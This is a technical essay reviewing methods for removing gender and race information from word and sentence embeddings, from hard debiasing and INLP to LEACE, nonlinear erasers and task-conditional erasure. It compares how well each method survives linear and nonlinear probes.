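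In Wang and colleagues' GloVe tests, GN-GloVe strengthened the gender association for mathematics and the arts. The effect was 0.55 in the ordinary vectors, which was not statistically significant, and 1.21 in GN-GloVe, which was. These scores can vary between studies. Wang and colleagues measured an effect of 1.82 for careers and family in GN-GloVe, while Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, measured 0.75.

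### Why the groups survive

Removing one direction out of 300 barely changes most distances. For two words w and v and a gender direction g of length 1, the squared distance splits into two parts:

|w − v|² = (w · g − v · g)² + |w⊥ − v⊥|²

Projection removes the part of the squared distance between two words that comes from their gender components and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose two female-leaning words have unit-length vectors with gender components of 0.20 and 0.15, which is a strong lean in Google News vectors, and a cosine of 0.5. Their squared distance is 1, and projection reduces it by 0.0025. For two words that lean opposite ways, with components of 0.20 and −0.20 and a cosine of 0.1, the squared distance falls from 1.8 to 1.64, or by 9%. The distance between words that lean the same way therefore barely changes, and words that lean opposite ways move only slightly closer together.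 Rescaling the vectors afterwards changes these figures a little.

This explains why existing groups remain, but they exist only because other directions correlate with the gender direction. The second coordinate in the earlier four-word example is an extreme case, since it still separates the two groups perfectly after hard debiasing.

Testing only the most extreme words makes a weak correlation look strong. Suppose the gender component is normally distributed across the vocabulary, and a linear function of the other 299 dimensions explains 30% of its variance. A linear probe using only those dimensions would put about 68% of all words on the correct side. Among the 2,500 most extreme words on each side of a 26,189-word vocabulary, it would be right about 87% of the time. An accuracy of 88.88% on extreme words is therefore compatible with much lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

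The labels also come from he − she, while hard debiasing removes the first principal component of ten pair differences. Any part of he − she at right angles to that component stays in the vectors, where a probe can use it. Anyone repeating the test should calculate the labels from the direction that the edit removes, or at least report the cosine between the two directions.

### Gender or topic

"Nurse" and "caregiver" are related in meaning whatever their gender associations, because both describe looking after people. A classifier that groups them may be using the topic of care instead of gender. The labels don't rule this out, because words at opposite ends of the gender direction also tend to differ in topic.

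In Gonen and Goldberg's word lists, the five most male-leaning words were "rookie", "burly", "hero", "training_camp" and "journeyman", and the top 500 male-leaning words also included "teammates" and "knee_surgery". The five most female-leaning words were "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy". An algorithm could sort many of these words correctly just by separating sport from clothing and motherhood.

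Other analyses of Google News vectors found similar patterns. In *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020), clusters of words about the military, power, sports and crime leaned male. Among clusters related to family, 38 leaned female and 19 leaned male. *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (2020) found that female-leaning clusters often concerned physical appearance and male-leaning ones leadership, sports and strength. Some of these patterns are themselves stereotypes, so topic and gender bias overlap.

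The neighbour test is especially open to this objection because it scores neighbours by their original lean. *Null It Out*, whose authors include Gonen and Goldberg, acknowledges the problem in a footnote. If science words originally leaned male, "chemist" may still count as male-biased after the edit because it lies near other science words. To get a perfect score, an edit might have to move "chemist" away from them, which would make the vectors less useful.

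Testing the classifier on new topics would help to separate gender from topic. A researcher would sort the words by topic, choose equal numbers of male-leaning and female-leaning words within each one, then train the classifier on some topics, such as medicine and sport, and test it on others, such as law. High accuracy would point to a gender signal that the topics share. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the classifier had relied on topic.

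The second control repeats the whole procedure with a direction unrelated to gender, such as hot − cold. The researcher would label the most extreme words, project out the direction and try to recover the labels. If accuracy were again close to 89%, the original result would mostly reflect a general property of embeddings, that no direction is independent of all the others. Gender would still be recoverable, but the result would be weak evidence of anything specific to gender. None of the later studies discussed below ran either control.

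The closest existing evidence comes from *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021). Dawkins took 32 adjectives that people stereotypically apply to women, such as "lovely", "prudish" and "hysterical". Dawkins then used a variant of WEAT to measure whether they were closer to 16 female-stereotyped occupations, such as "librarian" and "cashier", than to 16 male-stereotyped ones, such as "architect" and "judge". The adjectives and occupations mostly have little in common apart from the stereotype, with exceptions such as "infected" and "nurse".

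| Vectors | Association with explicitly gendered words | Association with stereotyped occupations |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.0694 | 0.0636 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.0000 | 0.0465 |
| GN-GloVe, without the gender coordinate | −0.0015 | 0.0664 |
| INLP | 0.0054 | 0.0171 |

Hard debiasing removed the adjectives' association with words such as "she" and "he", but 73% of their association with the occupations remained. Topic alone is unlikely to explain this, so I think Gonen and Goldberg were right that stereotypes survive, even if their own tests overstate how much. The word lists are short, and a test with many more adjectives and occupations would be more convincing.

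Some evidence also suggests that hard debiasing removes topic information. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) classified words by topic before and after the edit. Afterwards, the classifier more often mislabeled politics words as entertainment, and science words as politics or entertainment. We would expect these errors if the removed direction carried some topic information along with gender, although removing an arbitrary direction might also cause errors.

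### How later methods score

Several groups have since repeated the clustering and classifier tests. The table compares results from three of them, all for 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. Wang et al. and Ding et al. clustered 1,000 words, and Dawkins clustered 1,500. The classifier columns give the accuracy of an SVM, for which Dawkins used an RBF kernel.

| Method | Clustering, Wang and colleagues | Clustering, Ding and colleagues | Clustering, Dawkins | Classifier, Ding and colleagues | Classifier, Dawkins |
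|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Hard debiasing | 62.1% | 80.5% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 94.6% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 85.3% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| Double-Hard Debias | 55.5% | – | – | – | – |
| P-DeSIP | – | 79.1% | – | 85.5% | – |
| RAN-Debias | – | – | 80.4% | – | 96.0% |
| INLP | – | – | 57.1% | – | 74.8% |

The classifier results broadly confirm Gonen and Goldberg's. Ding and colleagues also repeated the neighbour test and found that hard debiasing lowered the correlation from 0.773 to 0.688 across the vocabulary and from 0.820 to 0.716 for professions.

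The clustering results agree less well. Hard debiasing scored 62.1% in one study and about 80% in the other two. For word2vec, Wang and colleagues got 74.3%, compared with Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5%. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues did not rescale the vectors to length 1, so k-means may have grouped some words by vector length. It isn't safe to compare a new method's clustering score with a hard-debiasing score from a different paper.

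A more basic weakness of clustering is that k-means favors the widest split in the data. Suppose four words lie at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), where the first coordinate is gender and the second is topic. K-means will split them by topic and score 50% on gender, even though the first coordinate separates the genders perfectly. A low clustering score can therefore mean that some other difference between the words is larger than the gender difference.

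This matters for Double-Hard Debias, Wang and colleagues' method, which deletes one principal component of the vocabulary before hard debiasing. It had the lowest clustering score in the table, and its accuracy on word2vec was 52.3%, compared with 74.3% for hard debiasing. But the method chooses which component to delete by how the deletion affects the same kind of score. On GloVe, its WEAT effects were almost identical to those of hard debiasing, at 1.53 compared with 1.55 for careers and family, and 0.15 compared with 0.16 for science and the arts. Double-Hard Debias may have removed more gender information than hard debiasing, but a classifier test would be needed to show it.

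P-DeSIP, the method of Ding and colleagues, first removes each neutral word's components along 11 differences such as he − she. It then estimates the lost part from other neutral words and adds that estimate back, after subtracting what gendered pairs such as "bride" and "bridegroom" contribute. Using differences instead of the gendered words themselves is meant to protect the meaning that paired words share, such as the link to weddings in "bride" and "bridegroom". P-DeSIP scored only slightly better than hard debiasing on clustering (79.1% versus 80.5%, where lower is better) and somewhat better on the classifier test.

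### Repelling biased neighbours

*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAN-Debias to break up gendered neighbourhoods, using gradient descent rather than projection. For each neutral word, the method finds which of the 100 nearest neighbours have a similarity to the word that depends on gender (indirect bias β above 5%). It then adjusts the word's vector to balance three goals: moving away from those neighbours, staying close to the original vector, and having a small gender component. Staying close to the original gets three quarters of the weight.

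RAN-Debias did well on a measure from the same paper, roughly the average share of a word's neighbours that have a high β. With a threshold of 5%, the score was 0.038 for the original GloVe vectors, 0.015 after hard debiasing and 0.006 after RAN-Debias. But when Dawkins ran the clustering and classifier tests, RAN-Debias did no better than hard debiasing.

The likely reason is that β measures only similarity along the gender direction. Both the method and its measure therefore miss words that stay similar along other directions, such as "nurse" and "receptionist" in the four-word example. The clustering test detects these words.

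### Removing several learned directions

Methods that remove directions learned from labels do much better on clustering. *Null It Out* reports that INLP reduced the V-measure, which scores how closely clusters match gender labels, from 100% to 0.31% in GloVe vectors. Associations in WEAT tests with names were also no longer significant. But the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and Dawkins's RBF classifier still recovered gender 74.8% of the time.

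Mean Projection gave a similar neighbour correlation, 0.745, by removing a single direction. It lowered the WEAT score for careers and family to 0.173, while INLP lowered it to 0.008. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that deleting 34 random directions after Mean Projection closed this gap on average. Deleting random directions alone did not lower the scores, so removing gender first was necessary, but INLP's further improvement probably came from having fewer dimensions.

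Davis, Jackson and Lizotte (2020), in *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition*, proposed D4, which works much like INLP but learns its directions from lists of masculine and feminine words. On the smaller Google News vocabulary, clustering accuracy fell from 99.8% to 95.9% after two deletions, 87.4% after four and 74.3% after six. On the full vocabulary, it was nearly 100% before any deletions, 71.6% after two, 67.4% after four and 68.2% after six.

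After six deletions, an RBF classifier scored 59.1% on the smaller vocabulary and 51.5% on the full one, far below the 88.88% for hard debiasing. It is unclear whether Davis and colleagues tested it on Gonen and Goldberg's 5,000 words or on the masculine and feminine words used to fit the projections. The comparison is unfair if they used the second set. They also ran the classifier with default settings, and a different classifier might have scored higher. *Null It Out*, for example, found that after INLP an RBF classifier did no better than chance, but a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

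More recent work has mostly used other measures. In 2026, for example, Kresin and colleagues used direct bias and WEAT but not the clustering or classifier tests.

### When the remaining groups matter

Dawkins argues that completely suppressing clusters and recoverability is "unnecessary for many practical applications", citing RAN-Debias, which did well on two tests of gender bias even though its words still clustered by gender. One test was SemBias, a set of analogy questions, and the other measured whether a model links pronouns to stereotyped occupations.

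I find the first of these unconvincing. SemBias asks which pair of words differs most like "he" and "she", so a method can improve its score just by shrinking neutral words' components along the gender direction. The result is weak evidence about whether the remaining clusters are harmful. The second test is more relevant because it uses a real task, but RAN-Debias was much less successful when Dawkins repeated the test with a newer model. Dawkins also acknowledges that researchers may not yet have tests that would reveal the effects of indirect bias.

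Gonen and Goldberg are more worried about applications that learn from neutral words. For example, a résumé classifier trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men could learn to mark down a few female-leaning words and then extend the penalty to similar ones, much as the SVM generalised from 1,000 words to 4,000 others. The effect on women who apply would be the same whether the classifier was responding to gender or topic.

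The risk therefore depends on how the vectors are used. A tool that only matches pronouns to occupations may work well with vectors that still cluster by gender, while a résumé classifier can use those clusters in many ways. People who publish vectors can't know how they will be used, so they have more reason to run the clustering and classifier tests than an engineer who can measure the errors of one application directly.

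## Checking with nonlinear and stacked classifiers

An eraser such as LEACE makes the groups' average vectors equal, which stops linear probes but leaves every other difference between the groups. After linear erasure of gender from BERT's vectors for biographies, a small neural network could still predict gender with more than 95% accuracy. Stacked linear classifiers, in which one receives another's predictions, can also recover it. Newer erasers target nonlinear probes, and the strongest bring the accuracy of predicting gender close to chance. But they also make the vectors less useful for predicting professions, and some loss is unavoidable when profession and gender are related.

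### Differences that remain when the averages are equal

Suppose one group's vectors lie at −1 and 1 on a line, and another group's at −3 and 3. Both groups average zero, so no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. But squaring each value gives 1 for the first group and 9 for the second, so a probe that can square its input separates them perfectly.

Groups can also have the same spread and differ in how two coordinates vary together. The four-word example is a case of this. After LEACE, the two female words and the two male words have the same average and the same spread in every coordinate. To recover their old gender, multiply the first coordinate by the third coordinate minus its average, 0.56:

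| Word | First coordinate | Third coordinate − 0.56 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.0048 |
| receptionist | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.0048 |
| engineer | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.0048 |
| captain | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.0048 |

The product is negative for both female words and positive for both male words. The same formula works after Mean Projection, with smaller numbers. A linear classifier can never get all four words right, but it can still get three, because guardedness limits expected loss, not accuracy.

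An eraser could also equalise the covariances, which would remove this particular signal but wouldn't be enough in general. For example, the eight points whose three coordinates are each 1 or −1 can be split into two groups by whether the product of their coordinates is 1 or −1. The groups have identical averages and covariances, but a classifier can still separate them using that product.

### What probes recover after linear erasure

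*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) measures how much nonlinear probes recover after several kinds of erasure. The probe was an SVM with an RBF kernel for GloVe word vectors, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units for biographies and tweets. The biography vectors came from BERT and a later model of the same type, RoBERTa. The tweet vectors came from DeepMoji, a model trained on emoji use. The race labels record whether a tweet is in African American or Standard American English, which is only a proxy for the author's race.

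| Edit | Gender, GloVe words | Gender, BERT biographies | Gender, RoBERTa biographies | Race, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 75.7% |
| INLP | 94.4% | 95.8% | 81.3% | 62.3% |
| R-LACE | 92.5% | 98.6% | 90.9% | 61.9% |
| Kernel erasure (KCE) | 96.2% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 73.6% |
| Gradient-based projection (IGBP) | 69.9% | 69.7% | 65.7% | 56.5% |

On the same GloVe vectors, a linear SVM scored 55.0% after INLP and 53.8% after R-LACE. An engineer who ran only the linear test would have concluded that almost all gender information was gone.

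Nonlinear results vary a lot with the probe and its settings. *Null It Out* reported that an RBF classifier did no better than chance on GloVe words after INLP, whereas Iskander and colleagues got 94.4% with the same type of classifier. The number of INLP rounds and the width of the kernel may explain the difference.

Iskander and colleagues did not test LEACE. Its result would probably be close to R-LACE's, since both methods can erase a two-group attribute by deleting a single direction, which leaves almost all the information that a nonlinear probe could use before.

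### When one classifier feeds another

A linear probe can't recover gender from the four words after LEACE, but two linear classifiers in sequence can. To see how, we can divide the first coordinate by 0.06, subtract 0.56 from the third, and divide the result by 0.08. This puts "nurse" at (1, −1), "receptionist" at (−1, 1), "engineer" at (−1, −1) and "captain" at (1, 1).

Suppose we train a linear classifier with one class per word, and the weights for each class equal that word's position. "Nurse" gets a score of 2 for its own class, 0 for "engineer" and "captain", and −2 for "receptionist". The other words also score highest on their own classes. A second linear classifier that receives only the predicted class can assign "nurse" and "receptionist" to one gender and the other two to the other.

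A linear probe doesn't find gender in the scores, because they are linear functions of guarded vectors. The leak comes from choosing the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, is also nonlinear.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves a general version of this result. If flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the attribute, a classifier with enough classes can identify the region, which reveals the attribute almost completely.

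A classifier with two classes can leak much less about gender than one with more classes. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 52% accuracy. Then a linear classifier that accepts or rejects people can't accept women and men at rates more than 4 percentage points apart, because its decisions would then predict gender with more than 52% accuracy. This bound holds however unevenly women and men are spread across professions.

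The same paper tested the many-class case on BERT's vectors for biographies. After R-LACE, linear classifiers predicting gender beat the majority guess by at most 2 percentage points. The researchers then trained pairs of linear classifiers. The first sorted biographies into a set number of classes, from 2 to 64, and the second predicted gender from the class. Four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all the information about gender.

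This is a worst case, because the researchers trained the first classifier only to reveal gender. In their tests on pairs of professions, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less gender information than classifiers trained to leak it. They did not report how much an ordinary classifier with many professions leaks, so anyone who deploys one should measure the leakage by training a probe on its predictions.

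### Kernel erasure and gradient-based projection

Kernelized concept erasure (KCE) runs R-LACE in the larger space that a kernel creates, which in effect adds features such as products of coordinates to each vector. In the tests above, KCE did no better than linear erasure and often did worse. Iskander and colleagues also point out that it does not protect against other kinds of probe, or even against the same kernel with different parameters.

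The four-word example suggests why. If we add the product of the two rescaled coordinates as a new feature, the groups' averages differ only in that feature, so a linear eraser deletes it. But both coordinates are still there, and a probe can multiply them again. More generally, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) state in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a kernel space protects only against linear classifiers in that space. It would guarantee full independence only if the mapped vectors were roughly Gaussian.

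Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), the method that Iskander and colleagues propose, replaces INLP's linear classifier with a small neural network. The network's output f(x) is positive for one group, negative for the other and zero where it is undecided. Each vector then moves towards the undecided boundary:

x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / |∇f(x)|²

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. The method then trains a new network on the edited vectors and repeats the step. If f is linear and has no constant term, the formula is INLP's projection. The vectors that the network classifies most confidently tend to move furthest, whereas following the gradient of the usual training loss would hardly move them.

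IGBP lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT embeddings of biographies from 99.3% to 69.7%, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. INLP removed far less gender information and lowered profession accuracy further, to 75.7%. Gender accuracy after IGBP was still well above the 53.7% that comes from always guessing "male".

Moving vectors towards one network's boundary doesn't necessarily remove the information. Suppose f were the product of the two rescaled coordinates in the four-word example. One step would move "captain" from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and halve the other words' coordinates too, so the sign of the product would still indicate every word's gender. IGBP's networks compute different functions, but a new probe can likewise find patterns that they didn't detect.

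### Minimising statistical dependence

Instead of trying to defeat one classifier after another, an eraser can minimise a measure of dependence between the vectors and the attribute. Akbari and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from n examples as

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n²

The matrix K contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, L contains the similarity of their attributes, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when texts with similar vectors tend to share the attribute. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent, in which case no probe can do better than chance.

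The Obliviator method alternates between two steps. First, it trains a small neural network to lower the HSIC between the network's output and the attribute while keeping the output related to the original vectors and, if available, the task labels. It then chooses functions of the output that have no covariance with the attribute and preserve as much useful information as possible. These functions become the input for the next round.

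To measure the information that remained after erasure, Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks and seven RBF SVMs with different settings, and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. Obliviator brought gender accuracy close to chance on BERT vectors of biographies. The best earlier method they tested left accuracy 8 percentage points above chance, or 14 points when BERT had been trained further on professions. Obliviator took about 8 minutes on one graphics processor for the standard BERT vectors and 73 minutes for the further-trained ones, in both cases without task labels.

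A side experiment in the Obliviator paper shows why relying on a single type of probe is risky. The researchers trained a larger network to erase gender in one step, without Obliviator's alternating rounds. Neural-network probes then scored at chance, but an SVM recovered gender with about 80% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural-network probes did about as well as the SVM, so they had earlier missed gender information that was still there.

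Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also minimise HSIC, but they preserve other information in a different way. An encoder turns each vector x into an edited vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the attribute label c. Training minimises

mean squared reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives the attribute separately, so z doesn't need to contain it, but z must keep everything else for the decoder to rebuild x. The method needs no task labels and doesn't train an eraser against a classifier.

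On BERT embeddings of biographies, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74% while reducing gender accuracy to about 56%. In the same comparison, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The method also did better than Obliviator with three other language models, although gender accuracy for one of them, LLaMA, was still about 63%. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for every method, so a single run will probably give somewhat worse results.

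They also tested for dependence directly by computing HSIC on new tweets, then shuffling the race labels 500 times to see how large it would be by chance. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence in the edited vectors. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples for one task and 10 of 20 for the other, when about one false alarm in 20 would be expected. The edit had made race much harder to recover, but the vectors still depended on it.

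### Mapping each group to the same distribution

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) reshapes each group's vectors until the groups have the same distribution. It first predicts each vector's group. It then rotates all the vectors and, separately for each predicted group, stretches or compresses each coordinate so that its values follow a standard normal distribution. It repeats the rotation and reshaping 70 times for biographies and 150 for tweets. Every step is reversible within a group, so in principle the method loses only the information about which group a vector came from.

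This guarantee fails when the classifier makes wrong predictions. If it mistakes a woman's biography for a man's, her vector goes through the transformation for men and ends up in the wrong place. Saillenfest shows that such errors keep the groups from matching exactly, even after many rounds. In practice, gender accuracy on biographies fell to 53.2%, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. On tweets, race accuracy fell to 50.2%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.0%.

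The table compares the nonlinear erasers on BERT biographies, for which profession accuracy was about 80% before any edit:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGBP | 69.7% | 78.8% | Iskander and colleagues |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
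| Autoencoder with HSIC | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |
| MUtE | 53.2% | 70.2% | Saillenfest |

The gender figures aren't strictly comparable because the probes differed. Saillenfest used scikit-learn's neural-network classifier, with at most 20 passes through the training data. Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers, and warn that scikit-learn's default network can underestimate how much information remains. MUtE's 53.2% may therefore be too favourable. Simai and colleagues' own results also depended on the probe. On one set of tweets, a four-layer network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, but a classifier that looks up the nearest examples reached 57.3%.

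### Is complete erasure possible?

Belrose and colleagues, who developed LEACE, conjecture that it is intractable to guard against every possible probe without seriously damaging the embeddings. Replacing every vector with the same one would erase the concept completely, but it would also erase all other information, and preserving that information is the harder problem.

A result from Simai and colleagues gives an upper limit. Let X be the original vector, C the attribute, and Z an edited vector that depends only on X and is independent of C. The information that Z keeps about X is

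I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits. The last term can't be negative, so Z can keep at most H(X | C), the uncertainty about X that remains once the attribute is known. If X fully determines the attribute, this limit equals H(X) − H(C), so the loss is at least H(C), which is one bit for two groups of equal size.

If the four words are equally common, they carry two bits of information, one of which is gender. Removing gender therefore loses at least one bit, and a task may need that bit. Keeping only the third coordinate loses exactly one. "Nurse" and "engineer" both become 0.48, "receptionist" and "captain" both become 0.64, and no probe can recover gender. A decoder that is given the gender can restore every word, but without it, the decoder can't tell "nurse" from "engineer". Any edit that keeps all four words distinct also leaves their gender recoverable,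 because a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise which vector belongs to which word.

The theory behind the autoencoder avoids this conflict by assuming that the content to be preserved is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that if the two are dependent, an eraser can't remove the attribute completely and keep the content intact. They simulated this by making one of three content variables depend on the attribute to varying degrees. Their method still erased the attribute and preserved the other two variables, but it lost more of the third as the dependence grew.

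*MUtE* draws on a 2025 analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, which shows how to reach the best possible balance between erasure and preservation under two strict conditions. The groups' vectors must not overlap, so that each vector reveals its group, and they must be matchable one to one. Real embeddings don't meet the first condition exactly, so MUtE sometimes applies the wrong transformation.

Removing all information about group membership also limits accuracy on tasks whose labels correlate with the group. Suppose that a yes-or-no label is "yes" for 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size. If the edited vectors are independent of the group, any classifier that uses only those vectors must predict "yes" at the same rate in both groups. If that rate is q, the error rate is at least |q − 0.8| in the first group and |q − 0.2| in the second. These bounds average at least 0.3,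 so accuracy can't exceed 70% with any erasure method that achieves independence.

Akbari and colleagues found that, with vectors from DeepSeek, a larger language model, and with profession labels available, Obliviator erased gender with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. They conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model represents gender and profession, and not necessarily a link in the real world. Better representations can reduce the loss, but where gender and profession are correlated in the data, no representation can reduce it below the limit set by that correlation.

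## When the attribute is correlated with the task

If most nurses in a dataset are women, anyone who can tell from a vector that a person is a nurse can also guess the person's gender. LEACE and similar erasers make this guess harder by making the average vectors of women and men equal across the whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, published in November 2026, proves that after such an edit, the vectors either lose their linear information about profession or still reveal gender among people with the same profession. An eraser can instead make the averages equal within each profession. This preserves more of the information needed for the task, but gender stays as easy to guess from profession as before.

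### Guessing from the label and conditional leakage

Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and 90% of the women and 30% of the men are nurses. Someone who knows a person's profession can guess their gender without seeing the person's vector. The vector may also contain information about gender that the profession doesn't, for example because it represents a biography with gendered pronouns. This additional information is called conditional leakage because it reveals the attribute (gender) even among cases with the same task label (profession).

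The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a convenient measure for both. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means every woman scores higher than every man.

To see how far the label alone can go, give every nurse a score of 1 and every surgeon a score of 0. The woman scores higher if she is a nurse and the man is a surgeon, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. They tie if they share a profession, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. The AUROC is therefore 0.63 + 0.34/2 = 0.80. For any label with two values, the same calculation gives

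AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2

where β is the difference between the groups in the rate of the label, in this case 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

An AUROC of 0.80 is also the most that vectors without conditional leakage can reach. Within each profession, they have the same distribution for women and men, so they can't improve on a guess from the profession. A higher AUROC would prove that the vectors leak more about gender than the profession reveals, but they could also leak more and still score below 0.80.

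Useful vectors unavoidably leak some information about the attribute through the label. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call this fundamental leakage in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. They also prove that if a representation improves predictions of the task label by some factor over a blind guess, it reveals some attribute by at least as large a factor beyond what the label reveals. The proof assumes that every task label is possible for every input, which is realistic when labels are noisy or subjective. The theorem doesn't specify which attribute is revealed, so it doesn't rule out protecting gender alone.

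### Why one edit can't remove both

Imagine a linear score for recognising nurses that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, whatever their gender. It has no conditional leakage on average, but the average for all women is 0.9 and the average for all men is 0.3. An eraser that makes these averages equal without changing the gap between professions has to lower women's scores by 0.6 relative to men's:

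| Group | Nurses | Surgeons | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, before | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Men, before | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Women, after | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Men, after | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The edit has created a gender difference within each profession that wasn't there before.

The general proof is just as short. Suppose that a linear score averages g₁ for cases with the label and g₀ for cases without it, and that these averages are the same in both groups. If a share π of a group has the label, the group's average is g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀). The two groups' averages therefore differ by

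β (g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score contains no linear information about the task. An edit that keeps linear information about the task therefore cannot satisfy linear guardedness both overall and within each label.

The result covers every method that guards the attribute overall, including LEACE and Mean Projection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also proves a version for nonlinear erasers. If the edited vectors are completely independent of gender, any score that still helps predict profession must depend on gender among people with the same profession.

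Nonlinear erasure also reduces task accuracy more when the attribute and the task are more strongly associated. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of African American English among happy tweets from 50% to 80%, with the opposite imbalance among sad ones. As the imbalance grew, erasing race with Obliviator lowered sentiment accuracy more. They attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the vectors are related. The accuracy limit at the end of the previous section would produce the same pattern if the test tweets were skewed too.

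Even when the attribute has zero association with the task, LEACE can leave it readable within each class. Suppose the task is to sort the four words from the earlier example by their third coordinate, with "nurse" and "engineer" in one class and "receptionist" and "captain" in the other. Each class has one female and one male word, so β is 0. After LEACE, the first coordinate is 0.06 for "nurse" and "captain" and −0.06 for "engineer" and "receptionist". Across all four words, no linear probe for gender has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, but anyone who knows a word's class can read its gender from the sign of the first coordinate.

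### Estimating the cost to the task

In the table above, the edit moves female nurses closer to male surgeons, which makes the two harder to tell apart. They are also the most common combination, so the task suffers. If scores follow normal curves with equal spread, and the task AUROC within each gender is Φ(Δ/√2), the AUROC for female nurses against male surgeons becomes

Φ((1 − β) Δ/√2)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Δ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the professions' average scores. For male nurses against female surgeons, 1 + β replaces 1 − β.

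Suppose the task AUROC is 0.90 before the edit and β is 0.6. After the edit, the AUROC falls to 0.70 for female nurses against male surgeons and rises to 0.98 for male nurses against female surgeons, a rare pairing. With equal numbers of women and men, 66% of all nurse–surgeon pairs consist of a female nurse and a male surgeon, so the overall AUROC drops to about 0.77.

An engineer can make this estimate before erasing anything. In the face-image tests described below, it explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this part of the loss across attribute pairs. But it applies only to linear classifiers, and it greatly overestimated the loss for neural networks.

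### How an overall test hides leakage

Suppose an auditor ranks people by the edited score in the table. Female nurses score higher than male surgeons, but in every other pairing of a woman and a man, the man scores higher. The AUROC for identifying women is 0.63, below the ceiling of 0.80, so the vectors appear to reveal less about gender than profession does. But within each profession, the score separates women and men perfectly.

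The overall figure doesn't show this because only 34% of woman–man pairs share a profession. A trained linear probe would detect even less, since after such an edit it makes the same prediction for everyone in the fitting data.

A better test compares only people with the same label. The attacker receives the label along with the vector. The tester computes the AUROC within each label and averages the results, weighting each label by its number of pairs. The separate results are also worth checking, because the average can hide a label for which the attack works well.

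*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* describes a system that compresses face images and then applies a different LEACE projection for each predicted task label. When the task was to detect smiling, a nonlinear attacker identified gender with 54.8% accuracy, compared with the 58.0% possible from the smile label alone. The researchers conclude that the vectors reveal no more about gender than the task prediction does. This comparison can't show whether the system reduced leakage within each label, though it may well have.

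### Erasing within each label

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the method proposed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, makes the attribute groups' averages equal within each task label:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of all the vectors, as in LEACE.
2. For each task label, subtract one attribute group's average vector from the other's.
3. Whiten these differences and delete the directions they span, at most two for a two-valued label and attribute.
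4. Undo the whitening.

Fitting the linear map requires examples labelled with both the task and the attribute. The same map is then applied to every vector, so new cases don't need known or predicted labels. Of all maps of this form that remove both differences, TC-LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the vectors.

In the four-word example, the difference between "nurse" and "engineer" is (1.2, 1.28, 0), and the difference between "receptionist" and "captain" is (0.96, 1.2, 0). These differences span the first two coordinates, so TC-LEACE sets both to zero and leaves only the third. The third coordinate still encodes the task, and even a nonlinear probe cannot recover gender from it. In larger datasets, TC-LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes within each label, and only on the data used for fitting.

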